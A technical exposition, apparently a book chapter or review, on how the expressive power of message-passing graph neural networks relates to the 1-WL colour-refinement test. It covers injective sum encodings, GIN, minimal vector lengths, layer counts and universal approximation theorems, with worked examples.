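Vertex identifiers can take a network beyond 1-WL. If the vertices of the six-cycle are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, vertex 1 receives messages from 2 and 6. If the two triangles are numbered 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, vertex 1 receives messages from 2 and 3. The network can now distinguish the graphs, but its output may also change when the same graph is numbered differently. Random numbers at the vertices also break the symmetry, but they make the output random.

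The third way to distinguish more graphs is to give the vertices precomputed structural features. If each vertex starts with the number of triangles it belongs to, every vertex of the six-cycle starts with 0 and every vertex of the two triangles with 1, so a sum readout separates the two graphs before any message passing. The induction still applies, so such a network cannot go beyond 1-WL run with the triangle counts as initial labels. It still cannot distinguish an eight-cycle from two 4-cycles, which contain no triangles. The review *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists cycle and clique counts, distance encodings and spectral encodings among the features in current use, but still gives 1-WL as the limit for standard message passing.

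The induction step assumes that a layer treats the neighbours as a multiset. Some networks instead number the edges at each vertex, so that a message also carries the number of the edge it came through. Garg and colleagues show that one numbering separates the two triangles from the six-cycle, while another, equally valid numbering does not. Each of the seven graph properties they consider still cannot be determined under some numberings.

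Replacing message passing with another architecture does not necessarily remove the limit. Random-walk networks feed sequences of visited vertices to a sequence model of the kind used for text. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) prove in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* that such a network, even when given every walk up to the length needed to cover all edges, distinguishes the same graphs as message passing if it has no positional encodings to mark when a walk returns to a vertex. The proof uses unfolding trees, which contain the same information as a collection of walks without such marks. Given only some of the walks, the network distinguishes strictly fewer graphs.

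## Building a network that separates everything 1-WL separates

After t layers, the vector of a vertex is a function $\varphi_t$ of its 1-WL colour, and this function can give different colours the same vector. A network separates everything 1-WL separates if each $\varphi_t$ is injective, meaning that it gives different colours different vectors.

Xu and colleagues showed that a network separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates if every layer function $f_t$ is injective on pairs of a vertex's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors, and the readout is injective on multisets of final vectors. Suppose the map $\varphi_t$ from colours to vectors in round t is injective, and u and v get different colours in round t + 1. Then their colours or their multisets of neighbour colours already differed in round t, and so did the corresponding vectors. Since $f_t$ is injective,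 u and v get different new vectors, so $\varphi_{t+1}$ is injective too. If the colour counts of two graphs differ after round T, so do their multisets of final vectors, and an injective readout gives two different outputs.

We still need to show that such layers exist. 1-WL assigns colours with a dictionary, but a layer must pool any number of neighbour vectors into one vector of fixed length. Xu and colleagues found one way to do this without losing information, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues independently found another in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (2018). The statement that message-passing networks are as powerful as 1-WL comes from these two papers.

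### Maximum, mean and sum

Suppose the neighbours of a vertex have only two different vectors, a and b. The layer can apply any function f to each vector before pooling.

| Neighbours | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | max(f(a), f(b)) | (f(a) + f(b))/2 | f(a) + f(b) |
| {a, a, b} | max(f(a), f(b)) | (2f(a) + f(b))/3 | 2f(a) + f(b) |
| {a, a, b, b} | max(f(a), f(b)) | (f(a) + f(b))/2 | 2f(a) + 2f(b) |

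For any f, the maximum is the same in all three rows, and the mean is the same for {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}. The sum can separate all three. For example, with f(a) = 0.1 and f(b) = 0.01, the sums are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.22.

Xu and colleagues show that, with a suitable f, the maximum preserves exactly which vectors occur, and the mean preserves exactly their proportions. Neither preserves the number of neighbours. For example, the carbon atom has four hydrogen neighbours in methane and three in the methyl radical. A network that pools by mean or maximum gives both carbons the same vector after every layer, while 1-WL gives them different colours after one round.

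The mean loses no information if the neighbours' vectors rarely repeat. If each vertex also starts with its degree, the network can in principle recover the sum by multiplying the mean by the degree, but it cannot recover the sum from the maximum.

Xu and colleagues trained networks with sum and mean pooling on nine datasets. In two of these, the graphs are Reddit discussion threads and every vertex starts with the same vector. On those two, mean pooling reached 50% accuracy with two classes and 20% with five, no better than guessing, while sum pooling reached 92.4% and 57.5%. Giving the mean-pooling network the vertex degrees as input, which in principle lets it recover the sums, raised its accuracy to only 71.2% and 41.3%. On the other seven datasets, sum and mean pooling differed by at most about six percentage points, and mean pooling did better on one of them, a set of possibly carcinogenic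 compounds.

### The sum-encoding lemma

Adding the neighbours' numbers as they are is not enough, because {1, 4} and {2, 3} have the same sum. The numbers need a suitable encoding first. Xu and colleagues prove that one exists if the possible vectors form a countable set, meaning that one can list them one after another, and every multiset has fewer than N members. Let Z(x) be the position of x in the list, and set

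$$f(x) = N^{-Z(x)}.$$

Different multisets then have different sums. With N = 10, the first three vectors in the list, a, b and c, get 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so {a, a, b, c, c, c} has the sum 0.213, and the digits after the decimal point are the counts. The bound on the multiset's size is needed because ten copies of b would sum to 0.1, the same as a single a.

The layer also has to distinguish a vertex's own vector from those of its neighbours. If a is encoded as 0.1 and b as 0.01, adding all the vectors gives 0.11 both for a vertex labelled a with one neighbour labelled b and for a vertex labelled b with one neighbour labelled a. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the vertex's own encoding by 1 + ε, where ε is irrational. With ε = √2, the two vertices get about 0.2514 and 0.1241.

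To see that this always works, suppose that a vertex c with neighbours X and a vertex c′ with neighbours X′ get the same value. If c = c′, the two neighbour sums are equal, so X = X′. Otherwise ε(f(c) − f(c′)) would equal a difference of sums of rational numbers, which is rational. This is impossible, because f(c) − f(c′) is a nonzero rational number and ε is irrational, so their product is irrational.

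### The Graph Isomorphism Network

Xu and colleagues built a network on this lemma and named it the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN. Despite the name it cannot decide isomorphism, since the 1-WL bound applies to it too. Its layer is

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \text{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\,h_v^{(t)} + \sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} h_u^{(t)}\Big),$$

where MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with at least one hidden layer. It maps each possible sum to the encoding that the next layer will need. If every vertex of the four-vertex path starts with 1 and ε = √2, the sum is about 3.41 at the ends and 4.41 in the middle. Let the MLP map 3.41 to 0.1 and 4.41 to 0.01. The next sums are about 0.2514 at the ends and 0.1341 in the middle, and they identify the signatures that 1-WL has in round 2. Graphs of a fixed size with finitely many labels produce only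 finitely many sums, and a large enough ReLU network can take any prescribed values at finitely many points, so the simulation is exact.

Without an MLP, each layer would only add numbers, and the network would count walks, which separate fewer graphs than 1-WL does. A single layer of ReLU units is not enough either. Xu and colleagues compare the multisets {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3}. For a weight w, ReLU(wx) is either 0 for all positive x or wx for all of them, so both multisets sum to 0 or both sum to 5w. Adding a constant inside the ReLU separates these two multisets, since ReLU(x − 1) sums to 0 for the five ones and to 3 for {2, 3}, but a single layer still cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

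For an output on the whole graph, GIN sums the vertex vectors after each layer and joins the sums into one vector. The number ε can be learned or fixed. In the experiments, fixing ε at 0 gave slightly better results on test data than learning it, although Xu and colleagues note that some rather contrived graphs are separable only with a nonzero ε.

### The construction with independent vectors

The network of Morris and colleagues needs no MLP, only the plain layer with two weight matrices. It keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so that no colour's vector is a combination of the others. The sum over a vertex's neighbours then determines how many neighbours of each colour it has. A layer does three things:

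1. A matrix turns the vector of the j-th colour into a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Summed over the neighbours, these vectors list how many neighbours have each colour.
2. A second matrix reads that list as the digits of a number in base n. No count exceeds n − 1, so different lists give different numbers.
3. The layer compares the number with a series of thresholds and outputs 1 where the number is larger and −1 where it is not. The thresholds lie between the numbers that occur, apart from one that lies above them all. The resulting vectors are again linearly independent.

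The matrices of steps 1 and 2 and the thresholds multiply together into a single weight matrix, and the activation function does the comparison.

On the four-vertex path, the first layer counts one neighbour for each end and two for each middle vertex. A threshold above 2 and another between 1 and 2 then give the ends the vector (−1, −1) and the middle vertices (−1, 1). In the next layer, an end has no neighbour of the ends' colour and one of the middle colour, while a middle vertex has one of each. Read in base 4, with the count of the ends' colour as the lowest digit, these counts give 4 for the ends and 5 for the middle vertices, and a threshold between 4 and 5 separates the two groups again.

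The construction leaves out the vertex's own vector. Morris and colleagues prove that this gives the same colour classes on graphs without labels. With labels, each layer also passes on the initial label. A graph with n vertices has at most n colours, so vectors of length n are enough, or 2n with labels. Morris and colleagues first use the sign function as the activation and then show that ReLU can replace it with twice as many layers.

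The weights depend on the graph because the thresholds depend on which numbers occur. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, point out that such weights suit predictions for the vertices of one graph but not the classification of many graphs. Xu and colleagues' construction uses the same weights for every graph, but according to Aamand and colleagues, its MLP may need exponentially many parameters in n.

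### Real-valued features

Atom types and fractions each form a countable set. The real numbers are uncountable, and for them, summing a single continuous encoding already fails to separate some pairs of neighbours. To separate {x, x} from {y, y}, a continuous function f from real numbers to real numbers must take different values at different points, so it is always increasing or always decreasing. If x < y, we can then raise x slightly and lower y until f(x) + f(y) returns to its original value. The new pair is different but has the same sum. For example, f(x) = x² gives 25 for both {0, 5} and {3, 4}.

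Two sums are enough for two neighbours, because x + y and x² + y² together determine the pair. Three neighbours need a third sum. For example, the multisets {0, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 6} both have the sum 9 and the sum of squares 41, but their sums of cubes are 189 and 225. In general, the sums of the first M powers determine M real numbers. Jegelka notes that a continuous encoding of up to M real numbers needs at least M coordinates, so the vectors inside a layer must be at least as long as the largest degree in the graph. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), Corso and others likewise found in 2020 that a vertex with d neighbours needs d pooling operations, which led to Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation, an architecture that pools in several ways at once.

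With ReLU, no number of coordinates is enough to give every multiset a different sum. Each coordinate of a ReLU encoding is linear between its bends, so {x − δ, x + δ} and {x, x} have the same sum on any interval where no coordinate bends. Still, a message-passing layer can approximate any continuous function of a neighbourhood whose values lie in a bounded range, as *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* recalls. Both hold because a larger network reduces the error these collisions cause without removing the collisions.

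Whether summing $e^x$ over a multiset separates different multisets depends on which values the features can take. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that different multisets of rational numbers always have different sums of $e^x$, so one real number per multiset is enough to tell them all apart. This fails for real numbers in general, since the sum of $e^x$ is 4 for both {0, ln 3} and {ln 2, ln 2}.

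Tal Amir and others generalised this in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs via a Finite Witness Theorem* (2023). Their finite witness theorem replaces a condition on infinitely many parameter values with the same condition at finitely many randomly chosen ones. It applies to non-polynomial activation functions that are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series at that point. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is one example. The theorem implies that message-passing networks with a single number per vertex can match 1-WL.

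### How long the vectors must be

Vectors of length n are far longer than those used in practice, which typically have a few hundred entries whatever the size of the graph. Aamand and colleagues reduced the length to order log n by choosing some weights at random.

In their network, every colour has a random bit string that is the same wherever the colour occurs. Each vertex sends its colour's string, and the receiver adds the strings position by position. For the multisets {a, b} and {a, a, b}, the sums in a given position differ exactly when the bit of a is 1, which has probability 1/2, so with 20 positions the chance that all the sums agree is about one in a million. Any two different multisets agree in a given position with probability at most 1/2, so order log n positions make an error very unlikely. The receiver then computes its new colour as a weighted sum of these sums modulo a prime,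 using further random weights.

Storing a random string for every possible colour would take too many parameters, so Aamand and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator, a small circuit that computes any bit of any string from a short random seed. A ReLU network whose size is a power of log n can carry out the whole layer. All vertices share the same random weights, so the output does not depend on the vertex names.

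No method can use much fewer than order log n bits per message. Aamand and colleagues prove this with a graph of separate stars, whose sizes range from 2 to about √n. Within two rounds, 1-WL gives each vertex a colour that identifies the size of its star, and distinguishing about √n sizes takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

In their experiments, messages of about 3 log n bits usually reproduced the 1-WL classes on random graphs. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific publications, 35 bits were enough in all 30 trials.

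Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On Dimensionality of Feature Vectors in MPNNs*, gave a short proof that one number per vertex is enough, with no chance of error. Morris and colleagues need n coordinates because n linearly independent vectors must have at least n coordinates each. But the coefficients in a sum over neighbours are always whole numbers, so the vectors only need to be independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. The square roots of the primes are an infinite set of single numbers with this property.

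The initial label of a vertex is thus the square root of a prime, and a layer computes

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{\gamma_t}{2}\,h_v^{(t)} + \gamma_t \sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} h_u^{(t)}\Big),$$

with one parameter $\gamma_t$ per layer. Let a be √2 and b be √3. A vertex a with neighbours {a, b} has the value 1½·√2 + √3 before the factor $\gamma_t$ and the activation. The coefficient with the half identifies the vertex's own colour, and the rest are the neighbour counts.

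The activation function must then produce numbers that are again independent over the fractions. Bravo and colleagues prove that it does so for all but countably many values of $\gamma_t$. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the different values that occur before the factor γ, and suppose that

$$\lambda_1\sigma(\gamma x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m\sigma(\gamma x_m) = 0$$

for some fractions $\lambda_i$ that are not all zero. For fixed $\lambda_i$ the left side is an analytic function of γ, so it has only countably many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. In that case all its Taylor coefficients would vanish, and since σ is not a polynomial, $\lambda_1 x_1^k + \dots + \lambda_m x_m^k$ would be zero for infinitely many k. For large k, however, the term with the largest $|x_i|$ and a nonzero $\lambda_i$ outweighs all the others. There are only countably many choices of the $\lambda_i$, and hence only countably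 many bad values of γ.

Since there are only countably many graphs with labels from a countable set, almost every choice of $\gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_{T-1}$ works for all of them. A single network with T layers then separates every pair of graphs, of any size, that 1-WL separates after T rounds. Bravo and colleagues stated in an earlier version of their paper that the same γ could be used in every layer. They withdrew that claim in the published version and proved the result only with a separate γ for each layer.

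| Construction | Vector per vertex | Parameters per layer | Same weights for all n-vertex graphs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | order n | exponential in n | yes | none |
| Morris and colleagues | n (2n with labels) | polynomial in n | no | none |
| Aamand and colleagues | order log n bits | a power of log n | yes | small probability |
| Bravo and colleagues | one real number | one | yes, and for every n | none, for almost every γ |

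The theorem of Bravo and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic, and its network stores in the digits of a single number what Morris and colleagues spread over n coordinates. The final 1-WL colouring of Cora has 2,365 classes, so a number needs at least 12 bits to take a different value for each class. In experiments on random graphs with up to 3,000 vertices, the precision the network needed grew roughly like log n, which fits the lower bound of Aamand and colleagues. With 50 bits, the network reproduced the 1-WL classes on the graphs of 26 benchmark datasets, even with one γ for all layers. Bravo and colleagues leave open how large a rounding error the network tolerates, and the encodings of different graphs can differ and still lie close together.

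### Why ReLU needs to grow

The result for one number per vertex does not extend to ReLU or other piecewise polynomial activation functions. Sammy Khalife and Amitabh Basu proved in *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks and the Role of the Activation Function* that every fixed network with such an activation gives the same vector to the roots of some pair of depth-two trees, although 1-WL separates those roots in two rounds.

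A two-layer ReLU network, for example, gives the same vector to the roots of some different trees. Suppose each root has two children, with k and k + 3 leaves in one tree and k + 1 and k + 2 in the other. After the first layer, a child's vector is a function of its number of leaves with finitely many bends, so it follows a straight line beyond some point. If k lies beyond that point, the children's vectors have the same sum in both trees, since k + (k + 3) = (k + 1) + (k + 2), and the two roots get the same vector.

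With quadratic pieces, three children with k, k + 4 and k + 5 leaves give the same result as three with k + 1, k + 2 and k + 6, because the two triples have the same sum and the same sum of squares for every k. For any degree, there are different multisets of whole numbers whose sums of powers agree up to that degree.

A ReLU network can avoid this failure if it grows with the graphs. Aamand and colleagues prove that the number of ReLU units in a layer must grow at least like log n. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and acts as a linear function on each. With too few units, it has too few regions, so two neighbourhoods with different messages but the same total fall into one region and get the same result.

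### How many layers are necessary

Making the vectors wider does not reduce the number of layers a network needs. The vector of a vertex after t layers depends only on its colour after t rounds, so a network needs at least as many layers as 1-WL needs rounds, although dividing messages by degrees can save one layer. On a path with n vertices, 1-WL takes (n − 1)/2 rounds, rounded down, because information from the ends has to reach the middle. A network that does not divide by degrees therefore needs 50 layers on a path with 101 vertices.

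Colour refinement takes n − 1 rounds in the worst case. *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and de Mel, 2025) studies the graphs that need this many rounds, called long-refinement graphs. Each round must add exactly one colour class, starting from a single class and ending with one class per vertex. The first round creates one class for each degree, so exactly two degrees occur in the graph. Eventually no class has more than two vertices, and the remaining pairs then split one after another, each split causing the next. The smallest long-refinement graph has ten vertices.

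Kiefer and McKay found infinite families of these graphs with degrees 2 and 3, but the families left gaps in the possible sizes. Kiefer and de Mel prove that the list for these degrees is complete. No such graph has 24 or 30 vertices, for example, or any other number that leaves a remainder of 6 or 12 when divided by 18, except 12. They also classify all long-refinement graphs with degrees up to 4. Swapping edges and non-edges in a long-refinement graph gives another one, so the classification also covers the graphs in which every vertex has at least n − 5 neighbours. The question is still open for the degrees in between.

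The classification concerns the vertices within one graph. For telling two graphs apart, Kiefer and de Mel prove that no pair of graphs with n ≥ 3 vertices each needs n − 1 rounds. If a pair did, the last class to split in each graph would consist of two vertices, and every other vertex would already have its own colour, matched by a vertex in the other graph. Each of the two vertices in one graph would then have a partner in the other whose neighbours have the same colours. The colours would therefore still match after the split, and 1-WL would never separate the graphs.

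Krebs and Verbitsky constructed pairs of n-vertex graphs that need at least n − 8√n rounds to separate. For two graphs with 10,000 vertices each, the worst case therefore lies between 9,200 and 9,998 rounds. Whether some pairs need n − c rounds for a constant c is still an open question. Most graphs need far fewer rounds, and in all the experiments of Aamand and colleagues, including those on Cora, the colours stopped splitting after at most five.

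## From telling graphs apart to approximating functions at a fixed size

For any two graphs that 1-WL distinguishes, some message-passing network gives them different outputs. Prediction needs more than that, because a single network has to come close to the right value on every graph in the domain. The order of the quantifiers shows the difference:

- Separation: for every pair of graphs G and H that 1-WL distinguishes, there is a network F with F(G) ≠ F(H).
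- Approximation: for a target T and every ε > 0, there is a network F with |F(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for every graph G in the domain.

Azizian and Lelarge (2020) point out in *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* that separating graphs allows a different network for each pair.

Three graphs with four vertices and three edges make a small example: the path, the star, and a triangle with an isolated vertex. A network that counts vertices of degree 3 returns 0, 1 and 0 on them, so it does not separate the path from the triangle. A network that counts isolated vertices returns 0, 0 and 1, so it does not separate the path from the star. A combined network that runs both side by side keeps both vectors at each vertex, updates each with its own layers and returns both counts, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the target is 5 on the path, 1 on the star and 8 on the triangle,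 the final step computes 5 − 4a + 3b, where a is the number of vertices of degree 3 and b the number of isolated vertices.

Message-passing networks run side by side form a single message-passing network. If some have fewer layers than others, they can be given extra layers that copy their vectors. So when there are only finitely many graphs, one network can separate every pair that some message-passing network separates.

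### Finitely many graphs

There are finitely many graphs with n vertices and labels from a finite set. Suppose 1-WL sorts them into M classes. A single network then computes any target that is constant on each class:

1. Use n layers of the kind that Xu and colleagues constructed, which give different colours different vectors, with the same weights for all these graphs.
2. Let the readout add up a power of n + 1 for each vertex, with a different exponent for each colour. As in the sum encoding of neighbours, the digits of the sum are the colour counts, so each class gets its own code.
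3. Let a perceptron map each code to the target value of its class.

With the codes in increasing order $x_1 < \dots < x_M$ and target values $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the perceptron can be

$$P(x) = y_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} (s_i - s_{i-1})\,\text{ReLU}(x - x_i), \qquad s_i = \frac{y_{i+1}-y_i}{x_{i+1}-x_i}, \quad s_0 = 0.$$

Its slope between $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ is $s_i$, so it runs in a straight line from one target value to the next.

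One layer is enough to tell apart the unlabelled graphs with four vertices, because all eleven have different degree sequences. The code for each graph can be the sum of $5^{\deg v}$ over its vertices v. The target function in this example is the number of triangles.

| Graph | Degrees | Code | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One edge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Two separate edges | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 0 |
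| Three-vertex path, isolated vertex | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Four-vertex path | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Triangle, isolated vertex | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 76 | 1 |
| Four-cycle | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Star | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 140 | 0 |
| Triangle with an edge attached | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 180 | 1 |
| Four-cycle with a diagonal | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 300 | 2 |
| All six edges | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 500 | 4 |

Six ReLU units are enough for the perceptron, since the slope changes at only six of the codes:

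$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{16}\text{ReLU}(x-60) - \tfrac{5}{48}\text{ReLU}(x-76) + \tfrac{1}{24}\text{ReLU}(x-100) + \tfrac{1}{40}\text{ReLU}(x-140) - \tfrac{1}{60}\text{ReLU}(x-180) + \tfrac{1}{600}\text{ReLU}(x-300).$$

For x = 180 the terms are 7.5, −10.83, 3.33 and 1, which add up to 1. So message-passing networks count triangles exactly on graphs with four vertices. They also count them exactly on graphs with five, because 1-WL distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs of that size. The six-cycle and the two triangles are among the smallest graphs that 1-WL fails to tell apart.

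### The best possible error

If the target varies within a 1-WL class, no network can beat the error floor of half the target's spread in that class. The construction above reaches this floor in every class at once. We only have to set $y_i$ to the midpoint between the largest and the smallest value in class i. On a finite set of graphs, therefore,

$$\min_F \max_G |F(G) - T(G)| \;=\; \tfrac12 \max_{C}\Big(\max_{G \in C} T(G) - \min_{G \in C} T(G)\Big),$$

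where C runs over the 1-WL classes.

The formula is easy to evaluate for triangle counts on the 156 unlabelled graphs with six vertices. Checking the ways six vertices can split into colour classes shows that 1-WL fails to distinguish exactly four pairs of these graphs. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, one graph in the pair is a six-cycle with k added edges between opposite vertices, and the other is two triangles joined by k edges that share no endpoints. The first graph has no triangles and the second has two. The smallest possible worst-case error over all 156 graphs is therefore 1, and a network attains it by returning 1 on these eight graphs and the true count on the other 148.

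The same formula holds for weaker networks if C runs over the classes of graphs that those networks cannot separate. Networks that pool by mean give every vertex the same vector on unlabelled graphs without isolated vertices, so all such graphs with six vertices form one class. Graphs in that class have between 0 and 20 triangles. The best error is therefore 10, compared with 1 for sum pooling.

### Real-valued features and the general theorem

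Vertex features are often real numbers, such as the charges of atoms. There are then infinitely many inputs and possibly infinitely many classes, and no perceptron can interpolate an infinite list of codes.

Azizian and Lelarge treat this case for a fixed number n of vertices. An input is a graph on the vertices 1 to n with a feature vector for each vertex. The domain K is a compact set of such inputs, which here means that the possible features for each graph form a closed and bounded set. One example is the set of all graphs with n vertices and features between 0 and 1. 1-WL uses the features as its initial colours, so 0.5 and 0.5001 are different colours, just as 0 and 1 are.

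The layers of their networks have the form

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = f_0\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} f_1\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_u^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are perceptrons of any size. The readout adds up the final vectors and applies one more perceptron. The closure of this class of networks is the set of all functions on K that some network in the class approximates uniformly to within ε, for every ε > 0. Azizian and Lelarge prove that

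$$\overline{\text{networks on } K} = \{\, f \text{ continuous and invariant on } K : f(G) = f(H) \text{ if } G, H \text{ are 1-WL-equivalent}\,\}.$$

Their paper states this theorem with "2-WL" instead of 1-WL. This 2-WL is the oblivious test on pairs, which is no stronger than 1-WL here because only the vertices carry features. For message-passing networks, the appendix uses the ordinary recolouring of vertices as the test.

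One half of the theorem follows from the bound on what networks can separate. Let f be a function in the closure. It is continuous, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. If G and H are 1-WL-equivalent and the network F is within ε of f, then F(G) = F(H), so

$$|f(G) - f(H)| \le |f(G) - F(G)| + |F(H) - f(H)| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every ε, so f(G) = f(H). Taking for H a renumbered copy of G shows that f is invariant.

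### The Stone–Weierstrass theorem

The converse rests on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises the fact that polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed interval. Let X be a compact space, and let A be a set of continuous real-valued functions on X with these properties:

- A contains the constant functions.
- Sums and products of functions in A, and their multiples by real numbers, are also in A.
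- For any two different points of X, some function in A takes different values at them.

Then A approximates every continuous function on X uniformly, to within any ε > 0.

Message-passing networks on K meet some of these conditions directly. K is compact by assumption. Each network is continuous on K because there are finitely many graphs on n vertices, and on each of them the network is a composition of continuous functions of the features. A final perceptron with zero weights gives the constants. To add two networks, we run them side by side and let the final perceptron sum their outputs.

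The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the features, but the product of two such outputs generally is not. Azizian and Lelarge therefore allow any continuous function in place of the final perceptron. This larger class contains these products, and it has the same closure as the original class because the vectors entering the last step are bounded and a perceptron can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range.

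The condition on separating points fails because a graph and a renumbered copy of it are different points of K, yet every network gives them the same output. Every network also gives the same output for the six-cycle and the two triangles when all vertices have equal features. Azizian and Lelarge solve this with a method from a 2005 paper by Vlad Timofte, which merges all 1-WL-equivalent inputs into one point. The merged space is still compact, and each network is a continuous function on it. For any two points of the merged space, some network gives them different outputs. The constructions for countable features suffice to show this, since two graphs with n vertices contain at most 2n different feature vectors. A continuous target that is constant on 1-WL classes is a continuous function on the merged space, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies to it.

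### How networks for single pairs combine into one

The theorem does not show how to combine many networks into one. For ReLU networks we can do this explicitly, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so a perceptron can compute maxima and minima. Let T be a continuous target that is constant on 1-WL classes.

1. For any inputs G and H, choose a network $F_{GH}$ that agrees with T at both. If 1-WL distinguishes them, take a network that separates them and rescale its output. If not, T(G) = T(H), and a constant will do.
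2. Keep G fixed. By continuity, $F_{GH}$ is greater than T − ε at H and at all inputs close to H, meaning those with the same edges and nearly the same features. Since K is compact, finitely many choices of H cover all of K in this way. Let $F_G$ be the maximum of the corresponding networks. It is greater than T − ε everywhere and still equals T at G.
3. $F_G$ is less than T + ε at all inputs close to G. Again finitely many choices of G cover K. The minimum of the corresponding networks $F_G$ lies between T − ε and T + ε everywhere.

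The resulting network runs finitely many separating networks in parallel and feeds their outputs to a perceptron that takes maxima and minima. The argument gives no bound on the number of separating networks.

The formula for the best error also carries over. Let T be any continuous target on K, and let d be half its largest spread within a 1-WL class. For each class, take the interval from the largest value of T minus d to the smallest value of T plus d, which is nonempty by the definition of d. An insertion theorem due to Katětov and Tong gives a continuous function that is constant on each class, with its value in that class's interval, so it is within d of T everywhere. Networks can approximate this function as closely as desired. The only difference from the finite case is that they may not reach the error d exactly.

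These results depend little on message passing. Azizian and Lelarge state theirs for any class of continuous invariant functions whose members can be run side by side and their outputs passed to a perceptron. The closure of such a class consists of the continuous invariant functions that take the same value on any two graphs the class cannot separate. They apply this to relational pooling, an architecture that averages over orderings of the vertices, although nobody had worked out exactly which graphs its restricted versions separate. For a new architecture, one still has to find out which graphs it separates. Geerts and Reutter (2022), in *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, give a way to bound this separating power by writing the network as an expression in a tensor language and counting its indices and nested sums.

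### What the conditions rule out

The continuity condition applies only to the features. Two different edge sets are never close to each other, so every function on unlabelled graphs is continuous and only the 1-WL condition remains. The theorem for message-passing networks does not cover real-valued edge weights.

A network whose output is continuous in real-valued features cannot uniformly approximate a discontinuous target, even one that 1-WL determines. For example, take two vertices joined by an edge, with features x and y between 0 and 1, and let the target be 1 if x + y > 1 and 0 otherwise. 1-WL determines this target, but it jumps from 0 to 1 as x + y rises past 1, while the network's output changes by arbitrarily little over a small enough step. The network's worst-case error is therefore at least 1/2.

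Compactness matters even when the features are bounded. For example, 1-WL distinguishes a six-cycle from two triangles when the six nodes of each graph have different features between 0 and 1, and the number of triangles is a continuous function that is constant on 1-WL classes. But as the features in both graphs move towards 0.5, the outputs of any fixed network approach a common value while the targets stay at 0 and 2, so the worst-case error is at least 1. The theorem does not apply because the inputs with six different features do not form a closed set. If the features must differ by at least 0.01, the set is closed and networks can approximate the count to within any ε. The number of separating networks that must be combined may grow as the minimum gap shrinks.

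Approximation can also fail when features are unbounded. On a graph with a single vertex and a real feature x, a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function of x with finitely many pieces, so its graph is a straight line beyond some point. It therefore cannot stay within any ε < 1 of sin x on the whole real line, though it can on any bounded interval if it has enough units.

The theorem does not bound the width of the vectors or the size of the perceptrons. Azizian and Lelarge expect the vector lengths to grow with n but do not determine how fast. However, n message-passing layers are enough for every target on whole graphs with n vertices, because 1-WL needs at most n rounds to distinguish any pair it can tell apart. Combining the networks for different pairs adds width but no message-passing layers. The perceptrons inside the layers and after the readout can still have many layers.

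The network is chosen after n, K, the target and ε, so this is a fixed-size result. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

### Values at single vertices

To predict a value for every vertex, Azizian and Lelarge add one step after the last layer. Each vertex's vector becomes

$$h_v + \lambda \sum_{u} h_u,$$

where the sum runs over all vertices of the graph and λ is a learned number. A perceptron then acts on each vertex separately. The closure of this class is the set of continuous vertex invariants that agree, vertex by vertex, on any two inputs whose 1-WL colours agree vertex by vertex. In other words, the value at a vertex may depend on its own colour and on the colour counts of the whole graph, and on nothing else. To see why, suppose two vertices in different graphs have the same colour and the graphs have the same colour counts.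 We can then renumber one graph so that all the colours match and the two vertices have the same number. The condition makes the values at the two vertices equal.

The sum over all vertices lets the output at a vertex depend on how many vertices have each colour. For example, the end of an edge has the same colour in a graph of two separate edges as in a graph of one edge and two isolated vertices, so a network without the sum gives it the same value in both. If the target at every vertex is the number of edges in the graph, 2 or 1, the error is at least 1/2 in at least one of the graphs. With the sum, if one layer computes the degrees and λ = 0.1, every vertex in the graph with two edges gets 1 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.4. In the other graph, the ends of the edge get 1.2 and the isolated vertices get 0.2. A perceptron that maps 1.4 to 2 and both 1.2 and 0.2 to 1 then gives the right answer at every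 vertex.

Azizian and Lelarge call the sum almost necessary for their theorem. If the closure has the stated form, then for any network in the class it must contain the function that gives every vertex the sum of that network's outputs. Without the sum, an exact result still holds, but only for targets that take the same value at any two vertices of the same colour, even if these lie in graphs with different colour counts.

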